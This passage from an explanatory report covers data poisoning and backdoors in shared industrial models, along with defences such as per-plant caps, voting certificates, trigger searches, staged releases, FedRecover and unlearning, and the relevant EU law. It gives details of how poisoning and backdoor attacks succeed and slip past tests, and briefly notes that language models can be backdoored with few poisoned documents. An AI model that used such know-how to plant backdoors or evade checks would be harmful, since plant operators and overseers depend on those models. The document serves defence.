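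*SCA*, by Xiao, Tang and colleagues, presents an attack of this kind for networks of industrial devices. Each hostile participant relabels its own data, trains on it, and creates several virtual copies of itself that send the same poisoned model. If $K$ participants are hostile and each creates $v$ copies, there are $K(v+1)$ hostile participants, counting the copies. This raises the chance that the server draws at least one of them in a given round. The paper reports that the attack works better than earlier ones, but the tests used pictures of clothes and everyday objects instead of industrial data.

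A new factory can't easily join a federation under a false name, because someone has to sign a contract and install equipment. Faking sites is easier where each machine counts as one, as in the Danish wind study, which treated 400 turbines separately. An owner of three real turbines might register ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave these Sybil attacks out of their analysis and assume that operators of working systems already protect against them. A vendor can protect against them by tying each site to a customer contract and a physical device, and by limiting the total weight given to any one customer's sites.

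### A hostile server

All the robust rules run on the server, so an attacker who controls it can skip them and send every plant a poisoned model without breaking into any site. Setting $f$ higher or choosing a better rule does not prevent this. In pooled training, an attacker who controls the vendor's cloud can do the same.

Most of the research, including Xiao and colleagues' work and the robustness proofs, assumes an honest server. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone who could compromise more than a tenth of all phones, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server as well. An attacker who compromises a tenth of the plants is less likely to control the server too, since a single plant may be a tenth of the federation. But an insider at the vendor would still find it easier to compromise the server than the plants.

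Cryptography can limit the harm a hostile server can do. For example, the oilfield defence by Aljumaily and colleagues lets each site verify that the published total includes its accepted update. A digital signature on the finished model would also let a plant detect whether somebody had replaced the file in transit, but only if the plant checks the signature. In Poland, some of the sabotaged controllers could have checked the signatures on new software, but CERT Polska found that nobody had turned the feature on. A signature made by the server would not protect against an attacker who controls the server and can sign the poisoned model.

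### Has it happened?

The evidence that shared industrial models can be poisoned comes from experiments, which don't show that anyone has poisoned one at a working plant. Attackers may prefer simpler methods, since someone who can stop a turbine directly has little need to corrupt the model that predicts when it will fail. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the same point about phones, where a capable attacker could steal passwords or demand a ransom instead of poisoning a model. Poisoning does, however, give attackers a way to affect plants they can't enter.

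A quiet case could also go unrecognised, because a slightly worse forecast can easily be blamed on a worn sensor. At the smaller heating plant in Poland, staff at first blamed even a turbine shutdown on an error by engineers from the contractors on site. CERT Polska treated the stoppage as a possible attack only because it knew of the others that day.

Attackers have tried to poison other systems that learn from many contributors. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein describes how spammers tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were supplying false labels, much as an intruder might by falsifying a plant's repair reports. Bursztein also describes a busy black market in online accounts, which gives spammers false identities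 that no industrial federation would offer.

The other case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies learn about new threats. The case is listed in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the research organisation MITRE, and in the vulnerability database AVID (2023). Someone used a tool called metame to produce many altered versions of a ransomware program. Some of these could no longer run but were still labelled as the same ransomware, so a detector trained on them would learn from broken files.

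Both attackers worked in bulk, which made them easier to notice. The altered ransomware files had identical compile times. An intruder at a plant might need far fewer false records. In the rare-fault example, changing 400 of 2 million rows was enough.

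## What protects a vendor that pools the raw data?

A vendor that pools raw data receives readings and labels, not model updates. The median, Krum and similar rules compare updates, so the vendor can't use them unless it calculates something separately for each plant. But unlike a federated server, the vendor can look at the records behind a strange result and retrain the model leaving out any one plant's data.

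To protect the model, the vendor has to keep track of which plant sent each row. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that any method that merges all the data and then trains on the result is vulnerable. An attacker who controls a fraction $\alpha$ of the sources can, on some tasks, keep the model's error above $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with a probability of more than 5%, however many rows the honest sources supply. With one corrupt plant in ten, this bound is about 1.4%, on a task where a perfect model exists.

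If the method keeps the sources apart and fewer than half are corrupt, the avoidable error can shrink towards zero as each plant supplies more rows. Konstantinov and colleagues compare each pair of datasets by looking for the model whose error differs most between them. They keep a source only if it is close to at least half of the others, and train normally on what remains. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the avoidable error is then at most

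$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $k$ is the number of honest sources and $m$ is the number of rows from each. For 20 plants with 100,000 rows each, one of them corrupt, this comes to 0.0009, compared with 0.0032 for a plant that trains alone.

The proof assumes that all honest plants' data comes from the same distribution. It also concerns average error, which a rare fault hardly affects. In the earlier 20-plant example, an intruder hid a fault from every plant by lowering the severity score from 100 to 90 in 400 of one plant's 100,000 rows. If each prediction is scored as either right or wrong, those rows can change a model's error on that plant's data by at most 0.4 percentage points. Two honest plants can easily differ by that much, so the filter would probably keep the intruder's data.

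*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) adds a trusted reference dataset, much like FLTrust's root set, so that a model can learn even when more than half of the data are corrupt. A fairly small reference set was enough in the paper's experiments, but for a rare fault, the set would have to contain examples of that fault.

### Capping each plant's weight

A vendor can cap each plant's share of the total training weight. In the 20-plant example, this cap alone would achieve little, because the intruder's plant supplied only 5% of all rows. But that plant supplied 80% of the rows for the fault, so the vendor also needs to cap each plant's share within each operating region, such as one fault on one type of machine.

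Suppose no plant may have more than 20% of the weight in any region. The 400 false rows then count as much as 25 ordinary ones, against 100 honest rows. The predicted score is

$$0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 100 = 98,$$

which is above the shutdown limit of 95 again. To get below the limit, the intruder would have to report scores under 75. If the vendor accepts any score from 0 to 100, only a cap of 5% or less rules the attack out completely, and a 5% cap requires at least 20 plants that have had the fault.

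If only one plant has had a fault, that plant has all the weight in that region, however low the cap is. The vendor must then either trust the plant or leave the fault out of the model. A cap also makes 400 genuine rows count as 25. The vendor can't rely on a cap to stop a backdoor either, because it doesn't know which region contains the trigger.

Caps are more useful against attacks that need a lot of false data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) tested poisoning attacks on artificial data and on data from a real testbed. Most needed long sequences of false readings, often longer than the training data. A plant limited to 5% of the weight couldn't have that much influence. But the paper covers only one type of detector.

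### Training without one plant

With 20 plants, the vendor can train 21 models, one on all the data and 20 that each leave out a different plant. In the example without a cap, the full model predicts a score of 92. The model trained without the intruder's plant predicts 100, and the other 19 stay close to 92. The vendor then knows which plant's rows to inspect and which plant to ask for repair reports.

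An honest plant whose data had taught the model to recognize a new fault would stand out in the same way, so a large difference doesn't prove an attack. Leaving out one plant at a time can also miss two poisoned plants. If each had supplied 200 of the false rows, leaving out either one would give a score of 93.3, still too low for a shutdown. To catch them, the vendor would have to train another 190 models, each leaving out a different pair of plants.

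Agreement between the models is easier to interpret. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use agreement between models to prove that a prediction doesn't depend on any single record, and the same reasoning applies to plants. If all 21 models give the same answer, leaving out any one plant would not have changed it. This protects against a plant that adds false records, but not against one that withholds true ones.

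The proof applies only to the readings on which the vendor compares the models, so a comparison on ordinary test data would miss a backdoor. If the vendor runs all 21 models on live readings, however, the trigger could make 20 of them classify a worn bearing as healthy while the model trained without the intruder's plant classifies it as worn. Each diagnosis would need 21 times as much computation, which may be acceptable for a small vibration model.

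### Estimating which plant drove a prediction

A vendor can also estimate the effect of leaving out plant $k$ without training again. A common approximation for the change in the prediction $f(x)$ is

$$\nabla f(x)^{\top} H^{-1} g_k ,$$

where $g_k$ is the slope of the model's error summed over the plant's rows, and $H$ is the curvature of the error summed over all rows.

In the 20-plant example, with half the squared error as the loss, each row for the fault adds 1 to the curvature, so $H$ is 500. The intruder's rows give $g_k = 400 \times (92 - 90) = 800$, so the estimated change is 800/500 = 1.6 points, while the true change is 8. The estimate is too low because the formula keeps the curvature fixed, although leaving out the plant removes 80% of the rows. Using the curvature of the remaining 100 rows gives the correct change, 800/100 = 8 points.

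The simple estimate is therefore least accurate when one plant dominates a region. It would still rank the intruder's plant far above the others, whose estimated effects are around 0.1 points. A vendor could use the estimate to choose which plants to leave out, then retrain to measure the real effect. Retraining matters even more for large neural networks, because the curvature is usually an approximation too.

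### Robust rules inside the vendor's own training

The vendor can also create the per-site updates that pooled training lacks. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, describes this as source-based learning. At every training step, the vendor calculates the gradient of the error on each plant's data separately and combines the gradients with a robust rule:

$$\operatorname{Agg}\big(\nabla \ell(w; D_1), \ldots, \nabla \ell(w; D_S)\big),$$

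where $D_s$ is the data from plant $s$. Each plant's error is an average over its own rows, so a plant gains no weight by sending more of them. What matters is the share of hostile plants.

The vendor calculates the gradients, so an intruder at a plant can't send an arbitrary update. This is a smaller advantage than it seems. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) points out that, in the setting Farhadkhani and colleagues studied, securing training against false data is as hard as securing the aggregation of gradients.

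A robust rule can fail badly when it is applied to individual rows without regard to which plant they came from. Hoang studied linear and logistic regression with $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned rows, using the geometric median or clipping. Given enough honest data with randomly oriented readings, the poisoners can make training stop at any model they choose once the model has at least $169H^2/P^2$ parameters, or about 1.7 million with one poisoned row per hundred honest ones. In a model that large, the gradients of honest rows point in nearly unrelated directions, while the poisoners can make all of theirs point the same way.

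Combining each plant's rows first gives a more informative gradient. Hoang conjectures, but hasn't proved, that this raises the model size at which poisoning becomes dangerous roughly in proportion to the number of rows per plant. Real differences between plants increase the vulnerability again, and the robust rule can still discard a rare fault, as it does in federated learning.

### One model per plant, one vote each

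A vendor can train a separate model for each plant and let the models vote, so the plants' data are never mixed. The method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which divided images into $k$ parts, trained one model on each part, and took the most common answer. A formula assigned each image to a part by its content alone, so adding or removing one image affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

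Dividing individual rows like this wouldn't protect a vendor from a poisoned plant. With 60,000 images in 1,200 parts, the guarantee can cover at most 600 false images, or 1% of the data. A plant with 5% of the rows would have some in most of the parts. The vendor should instead divide the data by plant. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to any kind of object, as long as poisoning one object can affect only one part. The paper applied it to networks of linked items, but a plant also meets the condition if its data train only its own model.

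Suppose that 21 plants vote on a reading, and 14 models report a worn bearing while seven report a healthy one. A poisoned plant can change only its own vote, whether it sends ten false rows or a million. If three plants switch sides, the result is 11 to 10 and the answer stands. If a fourth switches, it is 10 to 11. In general, the answer is certain to survive

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

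poisoned plants, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The vendor can use this guarantee, or *certificate*, even if some plants are already poisoned. If the vote is 14 to 7 and at most three plants are poisoned, honest data from those plants would have produced the same answer.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. This is a major advantage over robust aggregation, whose convergence proofs don't rule out a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned samples can backdoor a language model would also matter less, because all the samples from one plant could corrupt only one vote.

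However, the models mustn't share anything that an intruder can influence. Levine and Feizi also tested a version in which all the models use features learned from all the images, without labels. With 50 parts, this raised accuracy on small colour images from 70.2% to 90.9%. But the certificate then covers only false labels, because an intruder who falsified readings could corrupt the features for every model, much as the backdoor in the engine study spread through shared layers.

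### What voting costs

If only two of the 21 plants have had a rare fault, the other 19 plants' models were trained without examples of it and will probably outvote those two plants' models 19 to 2. The wrong answer is then certified to withstand the poisoning of up to eight plants, because the certificate measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is right. The vendor could count only the votes of the two models trained on the fault, but one poisoned plant could then tie the vote.

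Each model also learns from much less data. These are Levine and Feizi's results for the version that protects against any false image:

| Images | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images an attacker can add or remove* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small colour images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
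| Small colour images | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

*With the vote still certain to be right on half of the test images.

The votes were much more accurate than the individual models, partly because the models made different mistakes. But models trained on data from plants that have never had a certain fault all make the same mistake, so voting can't correct it. Gosch and colleagues found a similar problem when labels were scarce. Splitting a dataset with seven classes into 281 parts left only about four labels in each, and even with 80 parts accuracy fell to nearly 40%, compared with 79% for a single model. Letting the models label more examples themselves improved accuracy, but a model can't learn to recognise a fault this way if none of its labels include it.

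In the oilfield study, too, models trained at one site did much worse than a model trained on pooled data. Aljumaily and colleagues didn't test whether a vote would close the gap.

Computation is less of a problem. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) criticises voting because it can require thousands of models, but a vendor with 21 plants needs only 21, each trained on a fraction of the data. The paper's alternative is to train a single model and calculate a limit on how far poisoned data could have moved its parameters, which takes about four times the computation of normal training. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), such limits can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

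### Getting more from a small number of votes

With 21 plants, even a unanimous vote can't have a certificate against more than ten poisoned ones. With five plants, the maximum is two. Later methods try to get stronger guarantees from the same data:

- *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the data in several models. A poisoned part can then change several votes, but the certificates improve overall.
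- *Run-Off Election* (2023) holds a second vote between the two leading answers, which usually widens the gap between them.
- Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. On small colour images, ten parts withstood up to 26.5% more false labels than 1,000 parts did under the older method, measured by the median.

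The improvement from ten parts is measured in labels rather than plants, so it may help a vendor with few plants less than it appears to. An intruder who can change every label at a plant still controls that plant's vote. Another limitation is that the main results apply to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) uses each record's arrival time, and gives guarantees against unlimited false data if the attack lasts for a limited period. This could help when an intruder enters all the plants at once through a shared gateway, an attack that a vote by plant can't withstand. The vendor would have to record the arrival times itself, because the intruder could falsify a plant's timestamps.

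When the prediction is a number, such as remaining life, Hammoudeh and Lowd replace the vote with a median. Suppose operators change a bearing when the median estimate is 30 days or less, and 16 of 21 models give an estimate in that range. The median stays in that range as long as 11 of the estimates do, so five poisoned plants cannot change the decision.

They tested the idea on house prices, diamond prices, ground temperatures, life expectancy and spam. In the best cases, they could guarantee half of the predictions when 1% of the training records were corrupted, and 30% of them when 4% were. Dividing the data into many parts lowered the best certified accuracy by up to 28%. They divided the data by record, though, and there appears to be no published test of voting by site on industrial or time-series data.

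### Tests on time series

The closest tests are in *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 13 backdoor defences to forecasting models and tried them on road traffic, weather and electricity transformer data. None of the 13 uses voting or treats the site as the unit. In the main attack, BackTime, the attacker plants triggers at 3% of the time points in 30% of the channels (measured variables).

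The table gives results on the traffic data, averaged over three models. The last column measures how far forecasts are from the attacker's target when the trigger is present, so higher is better.

| Defence | Ordinary forecast error | Distance from the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Three filters that remove suspicious samples | 18.6–18.7 | 14.0–15.2 |
| PDB, the best existing defence | 19.0 | 22.4 |
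| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

These results weaken the argument that a vendor is safer because it can see the data. The filters evaluated all channels together, so the unaltered ones hid the false ones. Three other defences, which look for triggers in live readings, did about as well as guessing on this attack. PDB needs a set of clean data, but TimeGuard doesn't, because it starts training on the channels and time points that look most reliable and gradually adds others. A vendor should therefore check each sensor channel separately, not just each record or plant.

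*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) considers an attacker much like a compromised data supplier, who can change the training data but doesn't know which forecasting model the victim will use. In *BadTime* (2025), the attacker runs the training service itself and later sets off the backdoor by tampering with a few sensors or smart meters. That attacker could turn off caps and votes, so they can't protect the plants.

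### Models trained on everyone's time series

A vendor may start from a *time-series foundation model*, such as TimesFM, Chronos or Moirai, instead of training from scratch. These models learn from large collections of data before a vendor adapts them to its own plants, so poison in those collections could reach many vendors at once.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) attacked six such models, including these three, but it altered the readings they received after training, not the training data. Souly and colleagues' results with text may not carry over to forecasting models.

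Older evidence suggests that a backdoor can survive when a company adapts someone else's model. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) planted backdoors in published image and time-series models. The backdoors were designed to survive retraining and the removal of little-used parts of the network, and the time-series models still classified 97.2% of clean inputs correctly.

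A vote among the plants' models wouldn't remove such a backdoor. If the vendor adapts the same foundation model separately for 21 plants, all 21 could respond to the trigger with the same wrong output.

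## How can a plant catch a bad shared model, and how can a vendor undo it?

A plant usually can't see how the vendor trained a shared model, but it can test each new version before relying on it. The vendor can also release a new version to a few plants first. If poison still gets through, how well the vendor can remove it depends on what the vendor recorded during training.

### Testing on the plant's own records

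The simplest check is an acceptance test. The plant keeps some labelled records that it never sends to the vendor, runs each new version of the model on them, and rejects any version that does clearly worse than the current one. This catches poisoning that makes the model worse in general. It also catches an attack on a single fault, provided the plant has records of that fault. In the earlier 20-plant example, a plant with five correct records of the compressor fault would see all five severity scores fall from 100 to 92, below the shutdown limit. A plant that had never had the fault would miss the attack because it would have no records of the fault to test.

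A bad model can easily pass a small test. If a plant tests a new version on 30 recordings of worn bearings, a model that misses nearly one worn bearing in ten still has a 5% chance of recognising all 30. The plant should also check the results for each type of fault separately, and store the test records where someone who breaks into its main database can't change them.

A test on normal data doesn't reveal a backdoor, as the engine study by Mitra and colleagues showed.

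### Searching for triggers

To find a backdoor, the plant has to test the model on readings that contain the trigger. It doesn't know the trigger, but it can try likely ones. The engine model uses 17 sensors over 30 cycles, or 510 readings. A tester could take the record of a failing engine, set one reading at a time to an extremely high or low value, and check whether the failure warning disappears. That takes 1,020 trials per record, which a computer can run quickly. This test would probably have found the trigger that Mitra and colleagues used, a single temperature reading 3.5 standard deviations below normal in the last cycle.

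If the trigger needs two extreme readings together, there are about 519,000 combinations to try, and with three there are about 176 million. Testing extreme readings would also miss a faint pulse spread over many readings. Automated methods can work backwards from the model to a likely trigger, and *Delta-Influence* (2024), a paper on tracing poisoned data, lists several that use clean data. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that a federated server usually has no clean dataset for such methods. A plant often has one, so it may be better placed than the vendor to run the search.

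An unusual reading can be real evidence that a machine is healthy, so a warning that disappears doesn't prove there is a backdoor. The plant can compare the result with that of an older version or a model trained only on its own data. When Mitra and colleagues trained the engine model with Krum, its failure warning had an F1 score of 0.82 on ordinary data and 0.80 with the trigger added, so a sound model hardly reacts to the trigger.

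### Running the new version beside the old one

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test AI on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. In production, a plant can run the new version on live readings while staff keep acting on the old version's output. Engineers then look at the cases where their outputs differ.

A trial covers conditions missing from the test records, and it can expose a backdoor if the trigger occurs during the trial. But a rare fault probably won't occur in that time. If a plant has a certain fault once every two years on average, a one-month trial has about a 4% chance of including it.

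The comparison also fails if both versions are poisoned, or if the model changes slowly. Suppose engineers investigate only when a severity score moves by more than two points between versions. An attacker who lowers the score by one point per release would never trigger this check, but after six releases a score of 100 would have dropped to 94. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would catch the drift after three releases. Legitimate improvements add up in the same way, so someone still has to judge whether the change is right.

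### Releasing to a few plants first

In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how much damage a simultaneous release can do. The cause was a fault, not poisoning, and the file wasn't an AI model. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine configuration update for its Windows security software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update made computers crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but hospitals and airlines were among those disrupted, as TechTarget reported in *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*.

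CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis — Channel File 291* (2024) explains how the fault passed the company's tests. The new file format had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked up the missing value. Several earlier updates worked for the same reason. The update of 19 July was the first to require a particular value in that field, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing value. A backdoor gets through testing in a similar way, because the tests don't include the input that triggers it.

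Ten days later, about 99% of the usual installations of the affected software were back online. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release such updates in stages, and now does. Each update goes to a small test group, then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike waits after each step and rolls the update back if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates.

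A staged release would have limited this fault to the first group of plants, because the crashes began almost at once. It would also limit a poisoned model that makes obvious mistakes, but it does much less against a hidden fault. If the first group has five plants and the fault occurs at each one every two years on average, the vendor would have to wait about 14 months for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A backdoor could stay hidden for longer, since an attacker may never use the trigger at those plants.

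For this to work with federated learning, a plant shouldn't use the model from a training round for diagnosis until the vendor has released it as a version.

### Limiting what the model can do

The plant can also limit the damage from poisoning that nobody has detected. If a model sets a reactor's temperature, a separate controller can reject any value outside 180 to 200 °C. A poisoned model could still set the worst temperature within that range, which might waste energy or spoil a batch, but it couldn't overheat the reactor.

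A plant can limit the harm from a poisoned maintenance model by letting it bring inspections forward but never cancel them or switch off a conventional alarm. A backdoor that makes the model rate a worn bearing as healthy would then not stop the fixed vibration alarm from sounding. The plant would lose some of the model's expected savings, since it couldn't skip inspections of machines the model rates as healthy. Poisoning could still cause false alarms.

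CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. These thresholds work when a model's output is visibly wrong, but they don't help when the model wrongly reports "healthy", because that is a normal output. The fallback also depends on people who can still run the plant without AI, and the agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills.

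### Going back to an earlier version

Once a plant or vendor finds a bad model, the quickest response is to return to an earlier version. This takes minutes if each plant has kept a copy, and no one has to agree on who caused the problem.

Choosing which earlier version to restore is difficult. Cao and colleagues point out that the server has no way to tell in which round the attack began, so there may be no version that is known to be clean. At the large heat and power plant in Poland, the first signs of intruders dated from nine months before the sabotage. With monthly releases, a vendor in that position would have to go back about nine versions, and every plant would lose what the model had learned from clean data since then.

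Changing the model also doesn't correct the decisions that people made with it. If the bad version classified worn bearings as healthy, those bearings are still running. The plant should run a clean version over its stored readings and inspect every machine for which the two versions give different results. It can do this only if it logged the readings, which is one reason CISA and ASD's ACSC advise logging a model's inputs and outputs.

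### Retraining without the corrupt site

A more lasting repair is to identify the corrupt site, remove its contribution and train again. To find the site, a vendor that pools data can leave out one plant's data at a time, and a vendor that uses federated learning can search the updates stored on its server.

Removing everything the site sent is safer than removing only the records that look false. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated records still didn't remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that poisoned records that go undetected put the backdoor into the new model as well.

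How much poisoned data a vendor must remove depends on the attack. In the compressor example, removing 320 of the 400 false rows leaves 80 false rows and 100 honest ones. The honest rows now outweigh the false ones, so the predicted score rises from 92 to 95.6, just enough for a shutdown. With a backdoor, there are no honest rows to offset the false ones. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a language model, so an attacker who had planted 1,250 could lose 80% of them and still succeed.

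Removing a whole site solves this problem if only that site was corrupt, but the other plants also lose its uncorrupted data. That loss can harm them more than the attack did, as in Malkani's hospital tests. If the vendor knows when the intrusion began, it may be able to recover some of the loss by using records the site sent before then.

### Rebuilding a federated model from stored updates

Full retraining needs every remaining site to take part in every round again. FedRecover, developed by Cao and colleagues, avoids most of this work. The server starts again from the original untrained model, leaves out the malicious sites, and estimates the updates each remaining site would have sent. It can't simply reuse the old updates, because the sites calculated them for the poisoned model. When Cao and colleagues tried that, the resulting model was almost as bad as random guessing.

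Instead, the server corrects each stored update for the difference between the old model and the new one:

$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w).$$

Here $\bar g$ is the gradient the site originally sent, $\bar w$ is the model it received in that round, $\hat w$ is the rebuilt model in the same round, and $H$ describes how fast the site's gradient changes as the model changes. Suppose a site sent a gradient of 0.5 for a parameter whose value was 2.0, and the gradient changes by 0.3 for each unit change in the parameter. If the parameter is 1.0 in the rebuilt model, the server estimates a gradient of 0.5 + 0.3 × (1.0 − 2.0) = 0.2.

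The server estimates $H$ from recent rounds, so errors can build up. To limit them, it requests real updates from the sites in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. It also requests a real update from any site whose estimated update looks unusually large.

In one test, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor in a model that recognises handwritten digits, even though the server combined participants' updates using the trimmed mean. The backdoor worked every time. After either full retraining or FedRecover, it worked 1% of the time, and the model misread 7% of ordinary images. FedRecover required 88% less work from the participants than full retraining.

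That saving depends on a long training run. This test lasted 2,000 rounds, but the engine study by Mitra and colleagues had only 50. With the same settings, the sites would have to send real updates in at least 27 of those 50 rounds, so FedRecover would save at most 46%. Ten plants that are always online might do better to retrain in full, which also avoids relying on estimates. The proof that FedRecover ends up close to a fully retrained model doesn't cover neural networks.

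Cao and colleagues also tested FedRecover when the server missed some of the attackers. It usually did about as well as full retraining, except with FedAvg when the server missed 40% or more of the attackers. This result is less reassuring for a small federation, where one missed attacker may have a tenth of the weight.

Another option is to continue training the poisoned model on clean data. On the digits, this took about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover, and it did much worse when the clean images had a different mix of digits from the original training data. The same could happen if a machine builder used its laboratory recordings as the clean data.

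### Making a model forget

For pooled training, researchers have developed *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the effect of certain records from a finished model without retraining it. It was designed mainly to protect privacy by letting people withdraw their data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that current methods for removing poisoned data are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining.

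Unlearning results vary a lot with the method and the attack. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, gave each method a full list of the poisoned images, which a vendor would rarely have. Even with that list, one method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy at 2,500 falsely labelled images but not at 5,000.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned records were known. The method weakens the parameters that matter most for those known records. In tests by Schoepf and Foster, it lowered accuracy by an average of 5.68%, compared with 1.41% for their improved version. A vendor might use unlearning as a temporary repair while it retrains the model. If it knows the trigger, it should test the repaired model with it before sending the model to plants.

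### What the vendor has to keep

None of these repairs is possible if the vendor kept only the latest model. The vendor needs every released version, with a list of which plants used each one and when. For pooled training, it also needs the exact dataset behind each version, with the source and arrival time of every row and label. For federated learning, it needs the starting model, the shared model from each round, and each site's updates.

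Storage isn't a serious obstacle. For ten plants, a million parameters and 2,000 rounds, the models and updates would take about 88 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The whole engine study would fit in 30 megabytes.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because stored updates can reveal a plant's data to anyone who later breaks into the server, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A federation that uses secure aggregation has no individual updates to store, so full retraining is its only reliable way to remove a site, and it may have trouble identifying which one to remove.

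### What the official guidance asks for

The most relevant official advice is the voluntary guidance that CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies or agency centres published on 3 December 2025. The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts in which vendors explain what AI their products contain and where the models come from. Vendors that find signs that the AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately should tell customers. Operators should be able to switch AI features off, and should set out in a data-use policy what vendors may do with their data.

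The agencies mention data poisoning only briefly, and they don't discuss harm that reaches a plant through another customer's data. Their advice on sharing data with vendors is mainly about secrets leaving the plant. They also tell operators to keep their training data under their own control, but this doesn't protect them from bad records that other plants contribute to a shared model, and an operator could follow the guidance closely without ever asking whose data trained the model it uses.

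### What European law would cover

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave, including, where appropriate, by manipulating the training data. This requirement doesn't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, but the text of Article 15 is unchanged.

| Law | When it applies | Which shared models it could cover |
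|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | Safety components in, for example, electricity, gas, heat or water supply |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products other than machinery | 2 August 2028 | Safety components of products that need outside certification |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with the AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | AI that performs a safety function in a machine |
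| Cyber Resilience Act | Incident reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Models in connected products, and cloud services those products need to work |

Most of the models described so far would probably not count as high-risk under the amended AI Act, which excludes systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A model that inspects circuit boards or forecasts wind power would normally fall outside the high-risk rules. A model that shuts down a gas compressor to prevent an explosion would probably count as a safety component. A maintenance model for the same compressor is harder to classify, because its status depends on what happens if it misses a fault.

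Under the July amendment, the AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this should spare manufacturers a second assessment while keeping the requirements. The new requirements must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so they should include protection against poisoning.

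The Cyber Resilience Act has the widest reach because it isn't limited to high-risk products. It requires manufacturers of connected products to manage cybersecurity risks and deal with vulnerabilities. It would probably cover a vibration sensor that depends on the vendor's cloud for its diagnosis, along with that part of the cloud, but it might not cover a separate analytics service. If a high-risk system meets this law's cybersecurity requirements, the amended AI Act treats it as meeting those of Article 15 too, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

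The AI Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. The amendment doesn't settle whether retraining a shared model every month on new customer data would count as such a change.

### What to put in the contract

Until these laws apply, and afterwards for models they don't cover, a plant's protection depends largely on its contract. The amended AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies a model or component for it, but it doesn't clearly extend this to a customer whose plant merely contributes data. A plant that uses a shared model could ask its vendor to agree to the following:

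- to disclose whether other customers' data train the model, and how much influence any one of them can have
- to let the plant test a new version, delay it, or stay on the old one
- to keep the training records for a fixed period, long enough to cover an intrusion that goes unnoticed for months
- to tell every plant promptly if a contributing site turns out to be compromised, and which versions it affected

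In return, each contributing plant should have to promise to report any intrusion to the vendor, even if its own machines are running normally. The vendor may otherwise have no way of knowing that someone has broken into a customer's network.
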